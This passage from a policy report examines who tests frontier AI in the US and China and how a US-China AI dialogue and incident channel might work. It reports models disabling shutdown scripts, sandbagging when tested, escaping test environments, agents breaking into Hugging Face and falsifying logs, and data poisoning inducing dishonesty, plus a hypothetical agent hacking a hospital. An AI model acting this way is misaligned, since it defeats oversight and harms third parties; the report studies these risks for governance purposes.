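Others think CAISSI could gain prominence and perhaps money by working closer to the president. The argument is fairly strong in principle. The June order gives the NSA the decision on covered models and gives the two White House offices a direct advisory role, while CAISSI's parent agency is only one of the bodies that officials consult on the design of the process. Testers who can explain a result to Cairncross in person are more likely to affect what happens next than testers whose reports must pass through NIST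 and the Commerce Department.

The publication pause supports the critics but also weakens part of their argument. It began about four months before news of the move, while CAISI's staff still worked entirely within the Commerce Department, so their formal place in a technical agency had not protected their reports. UK AISI is not independent of ministers either, yet it publishes detailed findings about models from companies whose goodwill it depends on.

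It probably matters more who can change or suppress the testers' findings. CAISSI could work closely with the White House and still require that its technical staff write the conclusions, that officials remove only classified or commercially sensitive material, and that someone record the reasons for any removal. No such rules are public. There is also no sign yet of the extra money that would support the more hopeful reading.

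### What a foreign tester faces

A foreign institute that wanted to work with the United States would have difficulty understanding American results because the benchmark is classified. Most foreign testers could not compare code and settings with the Americans the way the Network's pilot teams did. At best, they could learn that the NSA considered a model covered. Close allies might get more through intelligence channels, but their civilian testing institutes might not be able to use it in published work.

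Secrecy about the procedure also keeps institutes from preparing to meet the criteria for trusted partners, for example by building the right secure facilities or screening their staff. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

Turnover makes informal arrangements fragile. A foreign director who reached an understanding with CAISSI's leadership in early April 2026 might have had to explain it to Burns, Fall and Raman in turn by the end of July. A written agreement would help, but CAISSI's own agreements cannot bind the NSA or the White House.

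The US government has not settled which agency is responsible for AI testing. CAISSI has a duty to represent American interests abroad, but the White House cyber office reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. A good relationship with CAISSI therefore does not guarantee access. A foreign government might prefer to deal with the NSA, which has more influence. But because the NSA is an intelligence agency that also conducts offensive operations, it may be unwilling to discuss its methods, and some governments would hesitate to share their own test results with it.

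CAISI's other work would also complicate relations with China in particular. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among the centre's main areas of work. A Chinese institute might reasonably wonder whether information it supplied for a joint evaluation would be used to compare the two countries' capabilities.

Congress could make CAISSI's position more secure. House Science Committee (2026) bill text from June would let the Commerce Secretary study moving the centre elsewhere in the department or making it a separate agency. Agency status would not give CAISSI authority over releases, but might make its leadership and budget more stable. CAISSI's work with UK AISI on Kimi K3 suggests that technical staff can still cooperate on open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out.

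## How China divides responsibility for testing

China requires some testing, while the United States relies on companies' consent. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess the chatbot's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. But these tests began as an extension of censorship, and most Chinese institutions that test for severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, have no power to delay a release.

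### Filing and testing before launch

The main binding rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, apply to companies that provide a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some duties can apply before launch, including certain security assessments and the filing. Others continue after launch, such as controlling content, protecting users and labelling AI-generated material. The rules also cover how companies handle and label training data, and regulators can inspect the data and the algorithms.

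A technical standard written by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, sets out the details of the tests. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American research group IAPS, the tests look for bias, privacy violations and politically unacceptable answers. An early draft of the standard also mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When officials began turning the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft of the national version left those risks out.

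The political emphasis follows from the CAC's existing work. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who Should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the regulator wanted to stop AI from upsetting China's controls on online content. The CAC had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chatbots were harder to control because they generate a new answer for each user, and censors can't read every answer before it appears. Testing a model before launch lets the regulator check a sample of its answers.

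A company that builds a service on another firm's model, such as a tutoring app, can't rely on that firm's filing. It has to register and assess the service separately. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau, which spent 2026 inspecting models and services that were already on file, found that many companies had misunderstood this. The bureau published its findings on 6 December. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, according to *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Leading developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers. Attackers could get around some models' protections to obtain personal details or internal passwords.

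The inspectors may have picked companies they already suspected, so the 60% figure might not hold for the whole industry. Still, all of these companies had been through the filing system. The bureau itself described filing as a condition of entry, not proof of safety. It complained that most operators focus on reducing their models' wrong outputs, and that they have little control over what happens to the data.

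The biggest gap concerns open-weight models, which include most of China's strongest models. Zhao points out that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, so a developer could arguably put a powerful model online for anyone to download without triggering the pre-launch duties. A model that a company used only internally would probably also fall outside them.

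### From political content to loss of control

Over about two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have broadened their attention to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents. The best record of this change is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024.

Even the first version did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Version 2.0 went much further. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in it. They consider its treatment of weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training gives models dual-use knowledge. Version 2.0 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers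 to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. It also suggested "circuit breakers" and a single control for shutting a system down in extreme situations.

Version 2.0 was weaker on open-weight models. It identified the risks that criminals could retrain them for malicious purposes and that their flaws could spread to every product built on them. It called for stronger assessment of such flaws but did not explain how to achieve this.

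TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as a less distant possibility. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so they could finish a task, or deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also cites models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. TC260 recognises that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

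The new version has a separate part on hacking. The dangers include people with little skill launching complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language, and an agent with a legitimate task that might start attacking other systems on its own. TC260 also lists the familiar weaknesses of open-weight models, but adds that outsiders struggle to audit the safeguards of closed ones.

None of this binds companies directly. Version 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe those checks. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the Framework a measuring stick that regulators can use to supervise companies. A company that ignored it would therefore be taking some risk.

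The Framework can also turn into binding rules fairly quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

China's mandatory rules will probably cover AI agents next. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said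 would be the first in the world. TC260's two guides on agents, one published in July and the other released for comment in September, are not mandatory. Companies currently have to test for politically unacceptable answers, but no binding rule seems to require them to test whether a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon.

### How CnAISDA was formed

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began with a wish to join other countries' testing institutes. In 2024, as the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of the Network, foreign policy experts told their Chinese contacts that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan. Some leading Chinese scientists and policy advisers who were worried about AI risks then pressed the government to create one.

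*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes what followed as a contest. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese national one. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and presented a similar body at the United Nations in September. Parts of the bureaucracy also competed to own the new institute. The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting without China as a member, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions.

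The government eventually settled on an association of existing institutions, so it did not have to choose one over the others or create a new agency. Canada and France had also spread the role across several organisations. The association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members of the association. Four are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Two are government-backed research centres, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The other two belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One is the China Center for Information Industry Development, and the other is CAICT, short for the China Academy of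 Information and Communications Technology. The institutes founded earlier in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, though Zeng, who leads the Beijing institute, is one of the association's experts.

The association's main purpose is to represent China abroad. It was not set up to test models, and in mid-2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

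The association's place in the government is also unclear. Sheehan heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, and an NDRC official has confirmed that it has government backing. But Sheehan could not tell whether the association has any power beyond its members' own. A foreign institute that contacts it can reach some of China's best experts, but they may not be able to commit the government to anything.

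### The members that test

CAICT runs a testing platform called Fangsheng, which initially covered concerns such as gender bias, violence and "public order and morality". In February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). Companies register to take part in its assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a developer with a worrying model could presumably choose not to participate.

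The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the work that most resembles a Western institute's. In July 2025 it published an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models and a framework, written with Concordia AI, for managing frontier risks. The evaluation covered risks that Chinese testers had rarely studied, such as strategic deception, and ran partly on Inspect, the British software the Network had used in its pilot. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought both the risks and the methods had moved closer to American and British practice.

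The laboratory published an expanded evaluation in 2026. In one experiment, contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest, including in subjects the bad data did not cover. In a set of 50,000 training examples, 1% would be 500, few enough for a careless labelling contractor to let through. The police inspectors who found developers leaving suppliers to supervise labellers were concerned with legal compliance, but this result suggests that poor supervision of training data could also be a safety problem.

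The evaluation also covered agents. The researchers studied how agents can gradually become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. They placed models in simulated escape scenarios to see whether the models would try to copy themselves or keep themselves running. They monitored agents in real online communities, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They also tested ways to reduce the risks, including one for repairing software vulnerabilities.

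These tests cover much of what the CAC's compulsory tests seem to leave out, but a bad result has no automatic consequence for the developer. The laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, so it has a stake in the results. BAAI, another member that runs tests, also develops advanced AI. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

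### Obstacles inside the Chinese system

China's bodies for testing and decision-making divide up roughly as follows.

| Body | Part in testing | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Runs the compulsory filing and testing | Writes and enforces the main binding AI rules |
| TC260, under the CAC | Writes test standards and the Framework | None directly, but regulators can rely on its standards |
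| Ministry of Public Security | Inspects models and services on file | Law enforcement |
| Ministry of State Security | Takes part in tests related to software vulnerabilities | No known role in releases |
| CAICT, under the industry ministry | Tests models that companies register | None directly |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Evaluates frontier risks | None |
| NDRC | No known tests | Co-signs important AI rules and coordinates policy |
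| CnAISDA | None of its own | None |

The CAC comes closest to combining expertise and authority. It serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so it has close access to the top leadership. It also oversees TC260, which has a new working group on AI safety that can draw on outside experts. But most of the CAC's experience is with content, and other institutions do the deepest work on severe risks. The gap between expertise and authority is still milder than in the United States, because the CAC already has the power to demand tests and would mainly need to add better ones.

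The CAC is also a poor fit for work with foreign institutes. It is a Party-centred, largely domestic organisation, and Sheehan does not know of it having extensive experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. The people who have that experience, such as the former diplomat Fu Ying and the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, mostly work outside the ministries.

Chinese testers also seem to have weaker ties to developers. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas China's rules give outside evaluators no continuing role in a laboratory, and officials have not proposed one. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint (*China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026) that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating a technology's effects on society. This evidence is indirect, because a company could share an unreleased model with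 testers without announcing it. CAICT also leads China's main AI industry alliance, so it has contacts that foreign observers may not see.

Open weights let testers with weak ties to a developer examine its model, but only after its release. That can be too late for a finding like the one in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment at UK AISI.

The US government added a further obstacle in March 2025 by putting BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but joint testing involves exchanging code, methods and sometimes access to models, and a cautious lawyer could advise against all of these. Other countries may find cooperation easier, since Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

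Sanctions have also affected academic contact. In spring 2026 a leading AI conference barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. Several Chinese scientific groups responded with a boycott, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. Testing methods often spread through such conferences, so the ban and the boycott could slow the convergence that Clark noticed.

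### New bodies and mandates in 2026

As of early December 2026, China does not seem to have created a national testing agency. In July it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 member countries including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The TC260 framework names the organization as a platform for aligning rules and technical standards. The organization could give China a testing network outside the existing one, but there is no sign yet that it will evaluate models.

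In China, the authorities began building a new safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, links the benchmark to concerns such as data leaks and false answers, which are closer to ordinary product quality than to severe risks. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to supervise AI safety and publish regular guidance on prevention. He did not say who would run it. If his ministry ran it, China would move towards the American arrangement, in which an intelligence agency has a large part in judging models.

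### Whether China takes severe risks seriously

There is reasonable evidence that China takes the risks of advanced AI seriously. A Politburo meeting in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks", and Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The Framework has become more specific about loss of control each year, and regulators are turning part of this concern into a mandatory standard. Companies have also begun to act. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from autumn 2026 include a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and limits on hacking by Moonshot's Kimi.

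Much of this evidence is ambiguous, however, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of hostile propaganda. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), Chen Yixin's article listed six risks, beginning with political security and then cyberattacks, for which American models were the main example. Loss of human control was not among them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety would count as unsafe in freer societies.

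Economic growth also has priority. The TC260 framework that describes models deceiving their testers also calls innovation and development the first task. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Similarly, some engineers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that they believe they are months or more behind the Americans and have not seen models that frighten them.

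Companies' promises are weak evidence either way. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments similar to those companies worldwide had made in Seoul. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed them in July 2025. AI Frontiers reported that year that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but many foreign companies had a patchy record too.

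Chinese officials are also suspicious of who benefits from the warnings. When American executives called for slower frontier development in September 2026, an editorial in the state-run China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials who believe this can still worry about the risks, but they are less likely to accept a foreign proposal for reducing those risks.

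China probably takes cyber misuse very seriously and loss of control somewhat seriously, as a problem that standards and state supervision can manage. Its rules on political content show how it handles a risk that is a real priority. The government made companies test before launch and gave a powerful regulator the job of enforcing this. The mandatory agent standard will be better evidence of how seriously China takes loss of control than speeches are, particularly if it requires tests for escape or deception and lets a regulator delay a product that fails them.

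## Official talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risks in 2024 and began again in 2026. The second attempt has gone further, producing a standing dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But little of this seems to be working yet, and China has not publicly confirmed some of what American officials have announced.

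### Geneva, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the first talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one, which included people from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the ministries for science and industry.

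The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, including loss of human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated this danger as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced technology to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials suspect that any American proposal to restrict a capability is a trap. He also thinks they found extreme risks abstract because China cared more about using AI across its economy than about building a human-level system.

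No second round followed. Biden's party lost the election that November, and Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. The talks probably depended too much on the Biden administration's enthusiasm to continue after it left office.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding before Biden left office. Meeting in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan valued it as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was likely to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no public way to check compliance.

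### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

The Trump administration became interested in talks after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in spring 2026. Days before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for communicating about AI, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their summit but did not formalise one (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). They agreed to create two economic bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Board of Trade seemed to be for "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls.

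On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. According to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the two men lead the dialogue and held its first session during that week's trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry described the session only as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits.

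The AI dialogue was attached to trade talks that were already on their eighth round, so an AI session did not need a special diplomatic effort like the one before Geneva. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too, and trade negotiators need help from other agencies to judge what a model can do.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. According to the White House's summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries will hold another exchange "by November 2026" and have agreed to establish a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same account, so there is little doubt that both governments accepted these points.

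The two governments use different names for the technology. The American side calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. An incident channel needs a shared definition of the systems it covers, though the difference matters little for a general discussion.

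### November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented this as part of the dialogue that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance.

This was an American expectation. The Chinese announcements in September had mentioned risks, benefits and incidents, but not testing. The phrase was also broad. Officials might describe published guidance, or technical staff might compare code, settings and failed runs, as the Network's teams did in their pilot. Neither would require one country to give the other access to an unreleased model.

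Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. They also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

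The next day Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms and contains no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole campaign or that a commander approves every strike.

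The table shows the position in early December.

| Subject | Who has confirmed it | What is known to be working |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | No public means of checking |
| AI dialogue | Both governments | One session, in September |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in principle | Nothing |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | Nothing |
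| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent, with only general language from China | Nothing |

The second session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but neither government seems to have announced that it took place. They may count the Shenzhen summit as that session. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised exchange probably meant the presidents' next meeting. If the summit was the session, it is unclear whether any technical staff took part.

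Trump and Xi have another opportunity to discuss AI at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation is among the expected topics of their meeting, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report citing the South China Morning Post.

The two countries' armed forces have a more established arrangement than the AI dialogue for avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. They have agreed rules of behaviour, while the AI dialogue has no public rules yet. While the presidents were in Shenzhen, officers met in Shanghai, reviewed a year's conduct under the military rules and set the agenda for their 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

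### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous. Companies have to report incidents to their own government, which needs a threshold for when to warn the other country. The warning has to go to a named recipient, and both sides need to know what happens next. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

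In a hypothetical case, an American company leaves a group of AI agents running overnight on a hacking exercise. The agents are supposed to attack practice machines, but they reach the internet and break into the network of a Chinese hospital group, looking for information that might help them complete the task. By morning they have copied some patient records and are still inside the network, but the hospitals are working normally.

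This example is hypothetical, but similar incidents have happened. The American broadcaster VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

#### Reporting at home

The American government cannot warn China about a break-in until it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The American reporting requirement of October 2026 has no stated penalty for noncompliance.

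Even a cooperative company might report late or get the facts wrong. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the agents in the hospital did the same, the company's first report could be wrong about which machines they had entered. An early warning marked as uncertain would be better than a complete account sent later, because the hospitals could start looking for intruders at once.

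#### The threshold

American officials would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a report would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The hospital break-in clearly meets that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the officials might not have to report the break-in while the hospitals were still working.

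A low threshold gives the other country more time to act, but it would produce more warnings and expose more of a company's mistakes. A high threshold protects companies but delays warnings. The two countries could combine these approaches by requiring notice of any break-in still under way, and of contained ones only if they had caused serious harm. Chinese officials would then hear about the hospital agents immediately, but might never hear about an agent that had opened one unprotected file and stopped.

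The most serious cases would need a separate route. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. Officials would need to agree in advance on which incidents qualify, because they would have little time to argue about it during an attack.

#### The recipient

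Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither of their offices would normally deal with intruders in a hospital network. In China, the CAC, the police and the Ministry of State Security could all have reason to get involved. If the American warning went to the Commerce Ministry, officials there would need to know which agency to contact.

The two countries have a poor record with direct lines. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI channel would need people on duty at night with authority to pass on a warning without first seeking political approval. Triolo expects it to need technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or in new bodies.

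#### The response

The hospitals' defenders would mainly want to know which addresses the agents were using, when the break-in began and whether the company had stopped it, so the first message need not explain how the model works. The Chinese recipient would confirm receipt, alert the hospitals and report whether the suspicious activity had ended. Meanwhile, American officials would make sure that the company shut down the agents and kept its records.

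Chinese officials would also have to decide whether the break-in was an accident. An intelligence agency could attack a hospital and blame a runaway agent. The company's records might support its account, but Chinese investigators would have little reason to trust them, especially if agents can falsify logs. An earlier exchange of testing methods could help, because if both sides had seen models escape from similar exercises, the American explanation would at least be plausible.

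The warning would be sensitive, since it would tell the Chinese government something about an unreleased American model and reveal a weakness in a Chinese network to the Americans. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected such information. A rule that they could use the information only to deal with the incident would be useful, though hard to enforce.

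Open-weight models would be a bigger problem for this design. If someone in a third country ran the agents on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, its Chinese developer would not know about the break-in, so the affected country would have to make the first contact. As well as warnings, the channel should therefore carry requests for help, including requests for technical details that might help defenders recognise the model's behaviour.

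### Political obstacles

The disagreement over chips that disrupted the Geneva talks has worsened. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times, Bessent's department had helped draft the restrictions, so He Lifeng has to discuss AI safety with an official who is also involved in limiting what Chinese developers can build.

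Bessent sees no contradiction in this. He told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. On 30 November China announced export controls of its own on some robots and their components, and Reuters reported that limits on selected AI products would follow.

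American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, but did not say that Beijing had approved it. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent told a congressional committee that "distill" was a polite scientific word for stealing, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

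This dispute makes joint testing of closed models particularly difficult. A tester sends a model many prompts and keeps the answers, which is also how a company would collect material for distillation. American officials would probably refuse to let a Chinese institute do this with an unreleased model. Exchanging testing methods avoids the problem because each country can run the tests on its own models.

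The two governments also disagree about global rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Chinese officials describe the bilateral dialogue as part of a wider effort in which the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments can set up an incident channel without resolving this disagreement, because it needs only the two of them and does not restrict what anyone may develop, but agreeing to act on each other's test results would be much harder.

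Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back is understandable. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger".

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China obtains concessions by presenting itself as the country that is behind, as many in Washington now think happened when it joined the World Trade Organization. A duty to report one's own incidents should be easier for both sides to accept than a limit on capabilities, because it applies equally whichever country is ahead.

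### Whether talks are worth holding for information alone

Several American specialists think modest talks would be worthwhile. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks. On the Chinese side, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that an incident mechanism requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

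Even the failed Geneva meeting showed the Americans that Chinese officials did not then take loss of control very seriously. That impression would have been out of date by September 2026, when TC260 took the risk more seriously in the third version of its framework. Regular meetings could help correct such impressions, but American officials could learn of this change without a summit because the framework was public.

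Sceptics doubt that talks will affect what either country does. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the notification system would be easy to achieve but wonders whether anyone will use it well. He points out that the arrangement leaves out private companies, and he expects them to keep competing much as before. Officials may also use the meetings to repeat their public positions. If Americans suspect that China has a hidden programme to build human-level AI, a Chinese denial is unlikely to persuade them.

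The case for talks is stronger if they require few concessions and produce information that is not already public. A general exchange of views requires few concessions but may only repeat public information. Sharing a list of duty officers or details of recent agent break-ins, or holding a working session on why two testers got different results, would meet both conditions. None of these requires the United States to relax its chip controls or China to accept a limit on development.

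The sceptics have the stronger case so far, because the public record contains one session with a vague agenda and a channel with no known staff. The two governments could improve on this before they settle their larger disputes by sending a trial warning about an invented incident and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

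## Choosing technical counterparts for American and Chinese testing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue between their countries. An exchange on testing would also need technical counterparts, one body in each country to work with the other on technical questions. Neither government has publicly named one.

The idea of such an exchange is older than the current dialogue. In April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, the American security think tank CNAS suggested sharing standards for testing and evaluation (CNAS, 2024). In November 2026, Bessent still described such an exchange as something he expected. That month the Taiwanese news site udn reported that officials had repeatedly discussed the agenda and participants for a session on 27 November. Neither government seems to have said whether the session took place or who attended.

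### Why leaders' agreements stall

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes much of the difficulty to how the two governments divide the work. Talks on testing need people who can evaluate a model and explain the result. They also need security officials who can judge how serious the result is and how much of it they can safely share with the other country, and someone who can get a decision from their own country's leaders.

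In both countries, different bodies hold the technical expertise and the authority to act on it. The Asia Society thinks this gap would hold up the talks even if both presidents wanted them to succeed. The presidents can open a channel by announcing a dialogue, but once the summit is over, no institution has both the knowledge and the power to turn it into a lasting process.

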